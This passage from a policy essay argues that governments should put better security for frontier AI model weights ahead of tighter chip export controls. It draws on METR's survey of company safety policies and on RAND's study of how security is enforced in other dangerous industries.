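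Companies have chosen most of their specific commitments themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds weight security among their common elements. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such policies, according to Anthropic. Publication lets outsiders see what a company plans to do, but a company can meet such a requirement even if its plans are modest.

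Governments have more experience enforcing security in other dangerous industries, and RAND has studied how they do it for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a working system needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for failing to comply. American weight security has hardly any of these at the federal level, whereas chip controls have all four, though they work imperfectly.

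### Where would the next effort help most?

Of the two policies, only chip controls still limit a thief after a theft. Since level 5 is out of reach for now, p will stay well above zero for any state that makes frontier weights a top priority. It would therefore be rash to drop chip controls on the assumption that developers can keep their models secure. Chip controls also slow the training of a rival's next model more than weight security does.

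Tightening chip controls further would not reduce small-scale uses, where a stolen model is most useful per chip, and it might give a state more reason to steal. Raising weight security from level 3 to level 4 would make theft by the most capable thieves less likely, which would limit both small-scale and large-scale uses. It would also help keep the weights from criminals, who could otherwise get them from a state or an insider. Given that governments have already acted on chips, their next priority should be weight security.

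Governments could start with the few models that developers withhold from the public because of their capabilities. Theft of these models would matter most, since no free model is likely to match them for months, and strict security would inconvenience the fewest people. A government could fund some of the security research, as Brundage suggests, and lend companies hackers skilled enough to test the defenses. For models whose equals will soon be free to download, security level 3 is probably enough, because level 4 would add only a few months of protection at a high cost.

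The 2025 rule also gave companies a reason to pay for protections that mostly benefit other people, by offering chips to those that met its security conditions. A new version could require level 4 security for licences for the largest data centres abroad. It would not cover data centres in the United States, which hold most frontier weights and need no export licence, so Congress would have to set the standard for those directly.
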